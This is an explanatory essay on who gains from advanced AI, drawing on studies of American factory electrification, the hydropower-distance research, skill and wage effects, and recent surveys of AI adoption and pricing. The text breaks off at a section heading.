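# Who gains from advanced AI? What the history of electrification suggests

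## What was electrification, and how can we tell who gained from it?

Electrification was the spread of electric power through factories, homes, farms and transport from the 1880s onwards. In American manufacturing, electric motors replaced steam engines and water wheels between about 1890 and 1940. Factories electrified faster than most of the economy. According to *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025), electricity supplied less than 10% of the horsepower in US manufacturing in 1900 and almost 80% by 1930, when only 10% of farms had it. Economists class electricity as a general-purpose technology, a technology that is used across most of the economy, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. Steam and computing are the other usual examples. Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, contrasts such technologies with a better bread oven, which only helps bakers,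 and thinks AI is probably a general-purpose technology too.

People who sell AI like the comparison too. In *Sam Altman Says Intelligence Will Be a Utility*, Dellinger (2026) reports that the head of OpenAI told an infrastructure summit that people will buy intelligence "from us on a meter", as they buy electricity or water.

People now often draw two lessons from electrification. The first is that it took decades to pay off, an idea that goes back to the economist Paul David, who compared the dynamo with the computer in 1990. As *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* recounts, some twenty years after the invention of the light bulb, only 3% of homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power that drove factory machinery. The second lesson is that the users of electricity grew richer than its suppliers. Kshirsagar argues in *Why the GenAI Infrastructure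 Boom May Break Historical Patterns* that utilities sold kilowatt-hours at regulated rates and so could not capture what factories gained from using them. Semafor's *What AI leaders can learn from Thomas Edison* applies this lesson to the AI business, describing language models as "the new electrons" and arguing that the fortunes lie in distribution and applications.

The two lessons lead to different advice for a power company's shareholders. Anyone who believes that the payoff was merely slow will tell them to be patient, while anyone who believes that the gains went to users will tell them to sell. We can't tell from either lesson which people gained, because a "user" of electricity might be a mill owner, a weaver in the mill or a person buying the cloth.

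### From the line shaft to unit drive

A steam-driven factory of the 1880s usually had one engine. It turned the line shaft, a metal rod about three inches thick that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of the floor. Belts carried the motion to shorter parallel shafts, and other belts connected those to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) uses engineering journals of the time to describe what it was like to work this way. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft. Belts to the upper floors ran through holes in the ceiling, and fire could spread through the same holes. All the shafting turned from morning to night, even when few machines were in use. If the engine or a line shaft broke, production stopped in a whole room or the whole factory. Estimates of the share of the engine's power used just to turn the shafting range from a third to three-quarters.

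The first electric motors changed little of this. Owners replaced the engine with a motor and kept the shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor in the basement drove 1,200 looms. Factories then began to use several motors, each turning a short shaft for one group of machines. General Electric's works at Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors set up like this by the early 1890s. Some people already advocated unit drive, in which each machine has its own motor, but it did not become the most common arrangement until around the 1920s.

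Unit drive removes the factory's overhead shafts and belts, so machines can stand in the order the work passes through them, cranes can travel overhead, and daylight can come through the roof. A failed motor stops only one machine, and a department can grow without anyone rehanging a shaft. The US Government Printing Office found room for forty more presses without adding floor area.

Saving energy was a minor part of the appeal. Fuel or purchased power was only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a factory's output. Unit drive also needed five to seven times the motor capacity of a group arrangement, so it usually cost more to install. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have put in motors "even if they required several times the power" of shafts and belts. Manufacturers wanted more output. F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised their reports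 in 1901 and found that production often rose by 20% or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. But these reports came from satisfied customers speaking to engineers, and Devine notes that conversion did not automatically bring gains, so Crocker's range is best taken as what a good conversion could achieve.

### The timeline

Thomas Edison began selling electricity from central power stations in 1882, and a factory probably first used electricity to run a machine in 1883. Devine's *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing* gives horsepower figures for each decade after that. The shares below are calculated from those figures. Steam includes both engines and turbines, and internal combustion engines make up the small remainder.

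| Year | Electric motors | Steam | Water | Events of the preceding decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 78% | 21% | First reliable motors above one horsepower (1885) |
| 1899 | 5% | 81% | 13% | Large-scale alternating current from Niagara Falls (1895) |
| 1909 | 25% | 65% | 7% | States begin to regulate utilities as local monopolies (1907) |
| 1919 | 53% | 41% | 3% | Purchased power overtakes factories' own generation (about 1917) |
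| 1929 | 78% | 18% | 1% | Unit drive becomes the most common arrangement |
| 1939 | 86% | 11% | 1% | Collapse of a large utility empire (1932); federal law to break up utility combinations (1935) |

The utility empire in the last row belonged to Samuel Insull, and its fall cost investors over $2 billion, according to Kshirsagar.

"Electric" in this table describes only the last step, the motor at the machine or the shaft. In 1909 factories themselves generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity, much of it with steam. By 1919 they bought the electricity for 57% of their motor capacity. The source of the electricity affects who gained, because a power company earns nothing from a factory that makes its own power.

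### Four places the money can go

Suppose a factory makes 100,000 chairs a year and takes in $1 for each after paying for the wood. (All the numbers are invented.) It employs 100 people: 20 machinists at $1,000 a year and 80 labourers at $500, so wages come to $60,000. The power company gets $5,000, and the owner keeps the remaining $35,000, part of which pays for the building and the machines. The factory then converts to unit drive, and the same 100 people make 130,000 chairs a year. At the old price, that brings in another $30,000 a year, leaving aside the cost of the motors. Here is what happens if the whole gain goes to one party.

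| Who gets the gain | Wages | Owner | Power company | Price of a chair | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (before conversion) | $60,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $1.00 | 60% |
| Workers | $90,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $1.00 | 69% |
| Owner | $60,000 | $65,000 | $5,000 | $1.00 | 46% |
| Power company | $60,000 | $35,000 | $35,000 | $1.00 | 46% |
| Buyers | $60,000 | $35,000 | $5,000 | $0.77 | 60% |

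Output per worker is 30% higher in every row after the first, so a productivity figure alone doesn't distinguish these outcomes. Who gains depends mostly on who faces competition. Workers get the money if other employers are bidding for them, or if they can bargain together. The owner keeps it if workers are easy to find and few rivals have converted. The power company can take it only if the factory has no other source of power and the company can charge this particular factory what the power is worth to it. If the factory could run its own generator, that would limit what the company could charge. Buyers get the money once rival chair makers have motors too and undercut one another. Economists call the buyers' part consumer surplus, the value that buyers receive beyond the price they pay. It is the easiest of the four gains to overlook because it appears in nobody's accounts.

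This assumes the factory can sell the extra chairs. If it can't, the owner can make the original 100,000 chairs with 77 people and let 23 go, and output per worker still rises by 30%.

The last column shows the labour share, the part of output or income that is paid to workers. The rest goes mainly to owners of capital. A falling labour share doesn't necessarily mean higher profits, though it is often taken that way. If the owner had to borrow heavily to buy motors and new machines, much of the extra $30,000 would go towards paying for them. Damron attributes the fall in labour share at electrified factories in North Carolina partly to heavier investment.

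Wage gains can also be divided unevenly among workers. If the workers' $30,000 all went to the 20 machinists, each would earn $2,500, five times a labourer's pay instead of twice. The average wage would still rise by 50%, just as it would if everyone got the same percentage raise. The skill premium, which is how much more skilled or educated workers earn than others, would capture the difference. It is distinct from skill bias, the degree to which a technology raises demand for skilled workers relative to unskilled ones. Skill bias affects the skill premium, but the supply of skilled workers also affects it, so a town that trains machinists quickly enough can see their premium shrink even while demand for them grows.

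### Why one factory's gain is not the economy's

Most of the good evidence on electrification comes from comparing plants, industries or places that adopted it with those that did not. These local estimates do not by themselves give the effect on the whole economy, because adoption also affects non-adopters.

For one thing, rivals shrink, because some of the 30,000 extra chairs will replace chairs that another factory would have sold. The clearest measurement of this effect comes from industrial robots. *Competing with Robots* (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) found that French manufacturers that adopted robots expanded their employment at the expense of competitors, and that employment across the industry fell. According to MIT News, hours worked at the adopting firms rose by 10.9% between 2010 and 2015, while a 20-percentage-point increase in robot use led to a 3.2% fall in industry-wide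 employment. A researcher who compared only adopters with non-adopters would have concluded that robots create jobs.

Electrification also lowers prices, and leaving this out makes the local estimate err in the other direction, towards understating the gain. If chairs get cheaper, they get cheaper by the same amount in a town without electricity as in a town with it. A comparison of the two towns therefore misses the benefit of lower prices, which may be the largest benefit.

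When a city's factories become more productive, workers also move there from elsewhere, which raises the city's rents and makes labour scarcer in the places they left. Hornbeck and Moretti (2018), in *Who Benefits From Productivity Growth?*, added up the effects inside and outside the US cities where manufacturing productivity grew in the 1980s. Inside those cities, the purchasing power of lower-skilled workers rose nearly twice as much as that of high-skilled workers, according to *Who Gains When a City Has a Productivity Spurt?* (2018), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. With the effects elsewhere included, the gains no longer depended on education and were larger, at 0.5% to 0.6% a year for the average worker from 1980 to 2000. Leaving out the spillovers had therefore understated the total gain and misrepresented who benefited, whereas in the case of the French robots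 it made the effect on jobs look too good. There is no standard correction for local estimates, so readers have to check which spillovers each one leaves out.

### Why researchers measure the distance to a waterfall

Even a local estimate is hard to get right because of selection. Factories chose whether to electrify, and the well-run ones may have done so first. Damron points out that factories may have been able to electrify because they were already more productive, and finds that corporations were more likely to electrify than partnerships or sole owners. If so, simply comparing electrified factories with the rest would count gains from good management or easier borrowing as effects of the motor.

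Researchers want something that pushed some factories towards electricity for reasons unrelated to how good the factories were, and hydropower comes close. Early power lines could not carry electricity far at a reasonable cost, so a factory near a hydroelectric plant could get cheap power and a similar factory farther away could not. Where these plants could be built depended largely on rivers and geology, not on the talents of local mill owners.

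Comparing towns near falling water with towns far from it may not fully isolate the effect of electricity, because the nearer towns may have had other advantages, such as older industry or better transport. *Powering Up Productivity* (Fiszbein, Lafortune and colleagues, 2020) deals with this by making two comparisons at once. It uses US census tables for industries in large urban counties from 1890 to 1940, and sorts the industries by how much power each needed before electricity arrived. Paper mills, for example, needed a lot of power and cigar makers needed little. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that productivity near hydropower rises by 40% in paper and 20% in cigars, while far from it the rises are 25% and 15%. The gap between the two industries is then 20 points near hydropower and 10 points far from it. Measuring the gap within each place removes the effect of anything that lifted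 both industries there, like a good harbour, and subtracting one gap from the other removes the effect of anything that helped paper mills everywhere. The remaining 10 points are the estimated effect of access to hydropower on an industry that needs a lot of power.

Fiszbein and colleagues find that, in places within 70 km of a hydroelectric plant, productivity in an industry that needed a lot of power (at the 75th percentile) had grown about 10% faster by 1920 than in one that needed little (at the 25th). The gains appeared only once electricity had reached manufacturing, around 1900, which counts against the idea that these places were pulling ahead anyway. The gains also came quickly, which is hard to reconcile with the view that electricity took decades to pay off. But when the researchers compare industries across the country and ignore location, they too find a long delay. They interpret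 this to mean that electricity's effects were fast wherever cheap power was available and slow for the nation as a whole.

The method cannot fully separate the benefit of electric motors from the benefit of cheap energy, and Fiszbein and colleagues accept that much of the effect may come from cheap energy. The double comparison also removes any gains shared by all industries and all counties, so the result is a local estimate. Finally, the method has to rely on county totals because the original census returns for individual factories no longer exist.

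Damron uses North Carolina state reports to follow 714 individual cotton mills between 1905 and 1926, comparing each mill with itself before and after it electrified. This keeps lasting differences between mills, such as a good site, from distorting the result, but mills that electrified just as they were about to expand for other reasons could still distort it. Distance mattered here too, since a hydropower plant made a factory more likely to electrify only if it was within about 30 km.

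## Why did electrification take decades, and is AI spreading faster?

For about thirty years before 1919, American factories bought more and more electric motors but became only slightly more productive. Manufacturing output per unit of labour and capital grew by less than 1% a year in that period, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the delay mainly to the factories that already existed. Their essay develops David's 1990 comparison of the dynamo with the computer.

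### Old factories in the way

Everyone in an industry can know that electricity is better while most of them keep using steam until their old engines and buildings wear out. For example, a mill owner might have already paid for a sound building, a steam engine and overhead shafting, which together cost $50,000 a year to run (the numbers here are invented). A new electric plant would cost only $40,000 a year to run, but building it would add $20,000 a year in interest and wear. The owner keeps the old plant because $50,000 is less than $60,000. A newcomer has to pay for a new plant either way. If a steam plant costs as much to build as an electric one, the newcomer compares $70,000 with $60,000 and chooses electricity.

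David and Wright date the real change to the 1920s, when investment conditions were good and firms built new plants designed around unit drive instead of attaching motors to old shafting. Many of these plants had a single storey, and their walls could be lighter because they no longer had to support the shafting.

Factories in the 1920s began to get more output from each dollar of plant, as we would expect if this account is right. The ratio of capital to output fell in 15 of the 17 major industry groups during that decade, after rising in all 17 between 1899 and 1909. Industries that electrified more also tended to improve more. Productivity growth also sped up in 13 of 14 major groups, which is hard to explain by a few lucky inventions in separate trades.

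David and Wright attribute only part of the delay to old factories. Electricity rates also mattered, and they began to fall substantially in real terms between about 1914 and 1917, as utilities built bigger power stations and longer lines. David and Wright likewise attribute only part of the surge to electricity. The war and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and after 1920 an hour of industrial labour cost 50% to 70% more, relative to other prices, than it had a decade earlier. That gave employers a reason to reorganise production regardless of what powered their machines.

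### Cheap power near the waterfalls

Fiszbein and colleagues find that factories near hydroelectric plants adapted to electricity faster, which suggests that redesigning the factory was not what took so long. On their double comparison, industries that used a lot of power near these plants were already about 4% ahead in output per worker by 1900 and about 11% ahead by 1920, a lead that lasted until 1940. Within about ten years of electricity's arrival, these factories had also changed how they worked, with more capital per worker and a wider range of occupations.

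The inventions that factories needed also came soon after. By 1895 one in ten manufacturing patents mentioned electricity. A cotton mill in Columbia, South Carolina, went electric in 1894 because its riverbank was too steep to use the river's power directly. Its specially designed motors were reportedly at least six times as powerful as anything General Electric had built before. Fiszbein and colleagues conclude that the main barrier was the price or lack of electricity, and that the need to reorganise production mattered less.

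When they ignore location, the gain appears only in 1930, 20 to 30 years later. The invented numbers below show how one set of factories can produce both results. Half the factories are near hydropower and half are far from it. The percentages show how much more output per worker has grown since 1890 in power-intensive industries than in the rest.

| Year | Near hydropower | Far from hydropower | Lead of the near places | Average of all places |
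|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1910 | 8% | 0% | 8 points | 4% |
| 1930 | 16% | 6% | 10 points | 11% |

A researcher who compares places sees a large lead by 1910, but one who has only the last column sees 4% and would probably date the gains to 1930, because a difference that small is easy to lose among the other reasons paper mills and cigar makers grow at different rates. The lead persists in the second row because power stayed cheaper near the dams. Even in 1947, manufacturers more than 70 km from hydropower paid about one cent more per kilowatt-hour, a difference of about half the average price.

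A comparison between places can't rule out that paper mills near the dams took business from mills elsewhere. In that case, the 1910 figures could be 4% near hydropower and minus 4% far from it. The lead would still be 8 points, but the average would be zero.

Cheap power probably also helped in ways other than lowering the power bill. Power made up so little of a typical factory's costs that even free electricity would have saved most owners very little. The bills were larger in industries that used a lot of power, but an 11% lead in output per worker suggests that cheap power led owners to make other changes, such as buying extra machines and rearranging them. If so, David was right that much of the gain came from redesign, and access to cheap power determined who could start, as Fiszbein and colleagues argue.

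### What held individual mills back

In the North Carolina records, only 5% of cotton mills used electricity in 1905, but 83% did by 1926. Damron finds that electrifying raised a mill's output per worker by about 10% relative to mills that did not electrify, so it is puzzling that so many owners waited.

Old equipment was part of the reason electrification took decades. Mills that ran entirely on steam were about 8 percentage points more likely to electrify by the next report than mills that ran entirely on water. Water power costs little once the wheel is in place, so owners of water-powered mills had less to save by switching. New mills had nothing to scrap, and after 1915 they overwhelmingly opened with electricity. Of the 136 mills that entered after 1919, only 19 did without it. Three of those had bought an existing factory, as David's account would predict. Five were in towns with no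 electrified mill, which looks more like a supply problem.

Access to capital also mattered. Among factories in other industries in 1915, those owned by corporations were 26 percentage points more likely to use electricity than those with a single owner. The gap was 9 points within the same industry and 3 points among factories with similar amounts of capital. Incorporation therefore seems to have mattered mostly because corporations had more capital, though owners who needed capital may also have incorporated to raise it.

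Mills gained very little from partial electrification. Mills that ran only on electricity produced about 11% more per worker than mills without it, while mills that combined it with steam or water produced about 1% more, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. These figures compare different mills, so the gap could partly reflect better management at the fully electrified mills. But Damron finds that a mill's initial productivity did not predict when it would electrify, which makes that explanation less likely.

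### The farms that waited longest

In 1930 nine in ten farms still had no electricity, because private utilities had little reason to build rural lines. A mile of line could serve dozens of large customers in a factory district, but in the country it might pass only three or four farmhouses, each with a few lamps and a pump to power.

In 1935 the federal government set up the Rural Electrification Administration, which made cheap long-term loans, mostly to cooperatives that farmers formed to build and run their own lines. By the early 1950s the great majority of American farms had electricity. The agency was not the only cause, since farm incomes also recovered and private companies began to extend their own lines. But the technology had been ready for decades, and the change was in who would pay for the lines and how long they had to repay the money. For farmers, then, the barrier was access,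 and it took public credit to remove much of it.

### Many firms use AI, but most use it lightly

Distance from a waterfall limited access to hydroelectric power. AI has no real equivalent, at least in rich countries, where an office with an internet connection can start using it the same day. AI should therefore spread quickly either way. Its benefits should also come quickly if access was what held electricity back, but slowly if the main obstacle was redesigning factories.

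The US Census Bureau asks businesses every two weeks whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. The share that said they had used it to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok 2026). The Bureau then widened the question to cover any business function, which immediately raised the measured share. On the wider question, the share of US businesses using AI rose from 17.3% in November 2025 to 24.6% in early October 2026, as reported in *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a page by the consultancy Kent Applied that tracks the survey. Figures from the Bureau's 22 October release, charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison 2026), show that large firms are much more likely to use AI than small ones.

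Other surveys find much wider use. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69% of firms actively use AI. Firm size probably explains part of the difference, because most American businesses are tiny and the Census figure counts each of them equally.

| Measure | When | Figure |
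|---|---|---|
| US businesses using AI to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| The same | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| US businesses using AI in any function | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| The same | Early October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US firms with 250 or more employees, any function | October 2026 | 40.7% |
| US firms with 20 to 49 employees, any function | October 2026 | 23.8% |
| Firms in four rich countries actively using AI | Published early 2026 | 69% |
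| Average time executives in those countries spend using AI | Published early 2026 | 1.5 hours a week |

To compare this with electrification, we need a measure that also counts each factory as either using electricity or not. Among the 1,140 North Carolina factories outside the textile industry that Damron could follow from 1915 to 1920, the share using electricity rose from 24% to 36%, or 2.4 percentage points a year. The share of American businesses using AI rose by about 7 percentage points in eleven months, more than three times as fast. But a firm counts as using AI even if one employee only used a chatbot to edit an invoice, which takes much less commitment than wiring a factory.

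The last row of the table better shows how deep the use is. An hour and a half is less than 4% of a forty-hour week, close to electricity's 5% share of factory horsepower in 1899. That similarity is not a sound basis for a forecast. David and Wright noticed a similar match between computers in the late 1980s and electric motors around 1900, and warned that such resemblances are more likely than not to be coincidences. They thought the history could show that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but not that a surge was coming, or when.

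Some people use AI heavily. Stewart (2026) reports in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, that near-daily use has more than doubled and that OpenAI's internal spending on AI coding is "soaring". But nine in ten executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues said AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the previous three years.

So far this looks more like David's story, since many firms have access to AI but few have seen gains. The evidence is still thin, because much of that three-year period predates today's models and an executive would hardly notice a productivity gain of half a percent. Firms that use AI lightly may also be like half-electrified mills, which got almost nothing from their motors while fully electric mills were doing well.

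### How fast AI is getting cheaper

High prices slowed the spread of electricity in many places, and AI's price is falling much faster than electricity's did. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, Roodman and Bye (2026) report Epoch AI's estimates of the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks, which are standard tests, here of mathematics, science and games such as chess. Over the last three years, that cost fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than eighteen months later, it cost 0.04 cents. Roodman and Bye calculate that AI's price is falling 54 times as fast as electricity's did in the century up to 1973, which implies that electricity got a little under 5% cheaper each year.

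However, firms pay for completed tasks rather than benchmark scores, and the price per task has followed a different path. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) compiled about 21,000 posted prices for more than 3,000 models. Tracking each model's own price, as statistical agencies do for software, Zhu finds that prices fell about 10% a year in 2025 and 2026. After adjusting for improvements in newer models, they fell by roughly half each year. But the price per completed task stopped falling. AI companies charge by the token, a short piece of text, and newer "reasoning" models use many tokens to work out an answer, so the increase in tokens per task offset the lower price of each token.

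Much of the gap between the thirteen-fold and two-fold estimates probably comes from different assumptions about the buyer. Roodman and Bye assume a buyer who always switches to the cheapest model that can reach a given score, while Zhu's index follows prices across the whole market. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the test and the level of performance. When Zhu left out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data, the ranking of models hardly changed, but the estimated yearly price change moved by two-thirds of its original size. Roodman and Bye caution against treating their own numbers as exact.

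Firms can therefore soon pay very little for last year's level of performance, though a firm that always moves to the newest reasoning model may save nothing on each task. Either way, the model's price probably isn't why most offices use AI for no more than an hour and a half a week.

### Can AI reorganise the firms that buy it?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) make an argument about AI similar to David's about electricity. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations will change more slowly and so set the pace of its effects on society. They give the example of medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulation and safety risks, so faster discovery could simply lengthen the queue for trials. Kapoor and Narayanan had already argued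 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that even transformative technologies such as electricity are "normal" in this sense.

They don't treat these obstacles as permanent. They start by finding the bottleneck, then ask whether trials can be made faster. But they also reject the opposite view, common among heads of AI companies, that a superintelligence would simply remove such obstacles.

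The case for faster change doesn't depend on superintelligence, though. Most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs, so they have much less to scrap than a steam-powered mill did. In the mill example, waiting made sense because a new plant added $20,000 a year. If switching added only $2,000, the yearly cost would be $42,000, compared with $50,000 for keeping the old plant, and the owner would switch at once.

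Unlike a motor, AI can also help plan its own installation. A mill owner who bought a motor still had to find an engineer to work out where the looms should go. A firm that buys access to an AI model can have it write software to link two old databases, redraft procedures and draw up training for staff. As models get better at this work, the cost of adopting AI can fall along with the cost of AI itself. New firms can skip the conversion, as the new cotton mills did after 1915, and Yotzov and colleagues find higher use of AI at younger firms.

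How much AI can shorten a delay depends on its cause. If a bank is slow because nobody has had time to rewrite its old software, AI can remove much of the delay. If a drug company is waiting to see whether patients survive three years, more intelligence won't shorten the wait much, though better trial design might. A hospital that has not settled who is liable for a wrong diagnosis is waiting for lawyers, insurers and perhaps a court. So AI will probably spread at very different speeds in different fields, reaching software and routine office work long before medicine.

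Reorganising a firm is also an open-ended job whose success is hard to check. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on such jobs and on tasks where success is easy to check. They cite research papers written by AI agents, which expert reviewers rejected. This is weak evidence about what the models will be able to do in two years, because writing a research paper differs from planning an accounts department and the models are improving quickly.

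On average, the executives expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% over the next three years. If AI can do much of the redesign, that forecast should soon prove far too low.

### Does a faster spread share the gains sooner?

Electricity spread slowly, which gave some places a long head start. Factories near the dams that used a lot of power kept their lead for at least twenty years after 1920, while most farms had no power in those decades. A technology that reaches everyone within a few years doesn't allow such long leads. The owner of the chair factory keeps the extra money only while few rivals have converted, so if all the chair makers convert in the same year, buyers get cheaper chairs almost at once. Considering access alone, a faster spread should reduce the gains from adopting early.

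Falling prices also help AI spread faster. Roodman and Bye find that the price of a newly reached level of performance falls at a rate of about 75-fold a year at first, slowing to about 5-fold a year two years later. If a firm pays heavily for the newest model to gain an advantage, its rivals can buy the same performance the following year for a fraction of the price.

But early adopters of AI are often firms that were already ahead. AI use is higher at more productive firms, according to Yotzov and colleagues, whereas the cotton mills that electrified first had not been more productive beforehand. Larger mills were more likely to electrify, just as larger firms now use more AI. If productive firms also get more out of each hour of use, AI will widen the gap between them and other firms, even though everyone can buy the same models. None of these surveys directly measures whether productive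 firms get more out of each hour.

Latecomers had some advantages in adopting electricity. In 1929, cotton mills in North Carolina got 77% of their power from purchased electricity, compared with 41% in Massachusetts, where the industry was older and had more steam and water power equipment to protect. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright think followers can move faster because the pioneer has already made the mistakes.

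Britain caught up on motors but not on productivity. Output per unit of input in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, three times its rate before the First World War but well below the American rate of more than 5% in the 1920s. David and Wright attribute part of the difference to schooling. American employers could hire from a growing supply of high-school graduates who learned new routines easily, while in Britain apprenticeships were declining and little had replaced them.

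Even if AI spreads faster than electricity did, a small firm could gain as little from it as the half-electrified mills gained from their motors. The firm can use the same AI models as its largest competitor from the day they come out, but it may have nobody with the time or training to reorganise the work.

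## Which workers gained when factories were reorganised around electricity?

When factories reorganised around electricity, the labourers who carried materials were the most exposed to job losses. In a shaft-driven factory, they often had to move materials back and forth between machines. Damron cites a 1934 estimate that handling materials took more than 20% of the average factory's wage bill. Once machines stood in the order of the work, with conveyors and cranes running on their own motors, factories needed far fewer carriers. Goldin and Katz (1998), in *The Origins of Technology-Skill Complementarity*, calculate from census records that labourers fell from 23.6% of manufacturing workers in 1910 to 14.3% in 1940. The First World War also contributed to this fall by pushing many industries to look for ways to save labour.

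Some craftsmen were displaced too. Fiszbein and colleagues give several early examples, including an 1899 patent application for a flat-glass machine that would "dispense with a number of skilled workmen". Factories that bought their electricity also no longer needed skilled men to look after the steam engine.

Most of the new jobs were on the production line, where workers minded a machine or repeated one step of the work. Machines with their own motors ran faster and hotter, so factories needed more mechanics to maintain them. Factories also hired engineers and office staff to plan and track the work. The white-collar share of manufacturing workers rose from 13.9% in 1909 to 15.7% in 1919.

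Whether workers gained from a production-line job depended on what they had done before. The invented chair factory paid its labourers $500 a year and its machinists $1,000. Suppose a job on the new line pays $700. A labourer who gets it is $200 better off, and a machinist who has to take it is $300 worse off. A farmhand who used to earn $350 doubles his income. Economists disagree about who gained from electrification largely because they were able to observe different kinds of worker among these three.

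### Did electric factories need more skill or less?

Goldin and Katz think electrified factories needed better-educated workers. The 1940 census was the first national one to ask Americans how much schooling they had, and it shows large differences among factory workers. Among blue-collar men aged 18 to 34, 27.6% had finished high school. The share was 10.8% in cotton mills, 43.3% in petroleum refining and 52.7% in aircraft plants. Goldin and Katz matched these figures to records of how much capital and electricity each industry used between 1909 and 1929.

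Industries that bought more of their power as electricity had better-educated workers. Among industries alike in capital per worker, growth and several other respects, one that got 18 percentage points more of its horsepower from purchased electricity had, on average, a 3.6-point higher share of high-school graduates among its workers. Using more horsepower, regardless of its source, did not have this effect.

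These industries also paid more. Margarine makers got 69% of their horsepower from purchased electricity, while timber producers got 28%. Goldin and Katz associate that difference with 23% higher pay for production workers in margarine, out of an actual gap of 33%. But they believe most of this reflects who worked there. A margarine plant that hired high-school graduates would have a higher average wage than a sawmill that didn't, even if electricity didn't raise any individual worker's pay.

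The link between electricity and schooling could also have another cause. Industries that bought electricity often had newer plants, and many had adopted continuous processes, which turn raw material into a finished product with few people handling it along the way. Goldin and Katz see those processes as a main reason for the demand for skill, with electricity reinforcing it. They also found a much weaker link with schooling when factories generated their own electricity, which is odd if electric motors themselves raised the demand for skill. They have no hard evidence on why. One possible reason is that factories with purchased power seem to have switched to unit drive more completely, while those with their own generators more often kept groups of machines on a shared shaft.

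They find a similar result for changes within industries, which are harder to attribute to fixed differences between industries such as margarine and timber. Across 253 industries between 1909 and 1919, a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of power from purchased electricity was associated with a rise of about half a percentage point in the white-collar share of the wage bill.

Gray (2013), in *Taking technology to task*, looks at what people did at work instead of how long they had been at school, and reaches a different conclusion. Gray finds hollowing out, meaning that jobs in the middle of the skill range declined relative to those above and below them. A government dictionary of occupations published in 1949 rated jobs for qualities such as strength, dexterity, clerical accuracy and dealing with people. Gray matched these ratings to the occupations in each census from 1880 to 1940,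 averaged them by state, and tested whether the mix of tasks changed more in states where factories electrified faster.

Electrification raised the demand for clerical, planning and people skills relative to physical strength, and reduced the relative demand for dexterity, which most middle-skill factory jobs depended on. In slides for a January 2012 talk, Gray gives the example of Illinois, where the average manufacturing worker had the skill level of a craftsman in 1880 and that of a machine operative by 1940. Electrification therefore favoured less skilled workers on the factory floor, but *Taking technology to task* finds that it favoured skill overall once office workers are included.

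The dictionary is a weak point because a job has the same rating in 1880 as in 1940. If electric tools made a machinist's work easier without changing the job title, Gray's figures would not show it. States that electrified quickly may also have been industrialising for other reasons. Gray tried to adjust for this using capital per worker, schooling and the share of immigrants.

Fiszbein and colleagues find much the same thing with their double comparison, which contrasts industries that used a lot of power with others, both near hydropower and far from it. Where electricity was cheap and useful, low-skill jobs made up a larger share of employment and middle-skill jobs a smaller one. The share of craftsmen was lower in every census year, though after 1920 the difference was too uncertain to rule out chance. Professional and technical workers gained, but only after 1930. These results are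 somewhat less secure than the productivity results, because there are no occupation figures for 1890 and the researchers had to compare levels in each later year rather than changes since electricity arrived.

One factory could produce all of these findings. The numbers below are invented.

| Workers per 100 | Before electrification | After |
|---|---|---|
| Labourers | 25 | 15 |
| Production-line workers | 30 | 47 |
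| Craftsmen | 35 | 22 |
| Clerks | 6 | 8 |
| Engineers and managers | 4 | 8 |

Goldin and Katz would conclude that the factory needs more skill, because the white-collar share rises from 10% to 16% and common labourers decline. Fiszbein and colleagues put labourers in the same low-skill group as most production-line workers, because the census categories don't separate them well. They would see that group grow from 55% to 62%, while their middle group, craftsmen and clerks, shrinks from 41% to 30%. Gray would see jobs that require dexterity disappear and jobs that require planning multiply.

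Regrouping the jobs doesn't explain why electrified industries had better-educated production workers, though. In the example, craftsmen fall from 39% of blue-collar workers to 26%, so we might expect production workers to become less educated. But schooling and craft skill are probably different. A glassblower might have left school at twelve and then spent years learning the trade. Employers in the newer industries wanted people who could read a drawing, knew some chemistry or understood "electric wire sizes and insulation", most of which a high school could teach. Electrification could have raised the value of what people learned in school while lowering the value of what they learned on the job. If so, Goldin and Katz are right, and so is Gray, because they describe different kinds of skill.

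The findings on clerks are harder to reconcile. Gray finds that electrification increased the demand for clerical work, and Goldin and Katz find more white-collar pay in industries that bought more electricity. But Fiszbein and colleagues find that by 1940 clerks and sales staff each made up a smaller share of workers in the industries and places that benefited most from electricity. Companies may have moved their offices away from their plants, so that a state gained clerks while its factory districts lost them. The difference in dates may also explain the conflict, since Goldin and Katz's white-collar figures stop in 1919. None of the three studies tests either explanation.

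### Pay inside the mill and pay in the town

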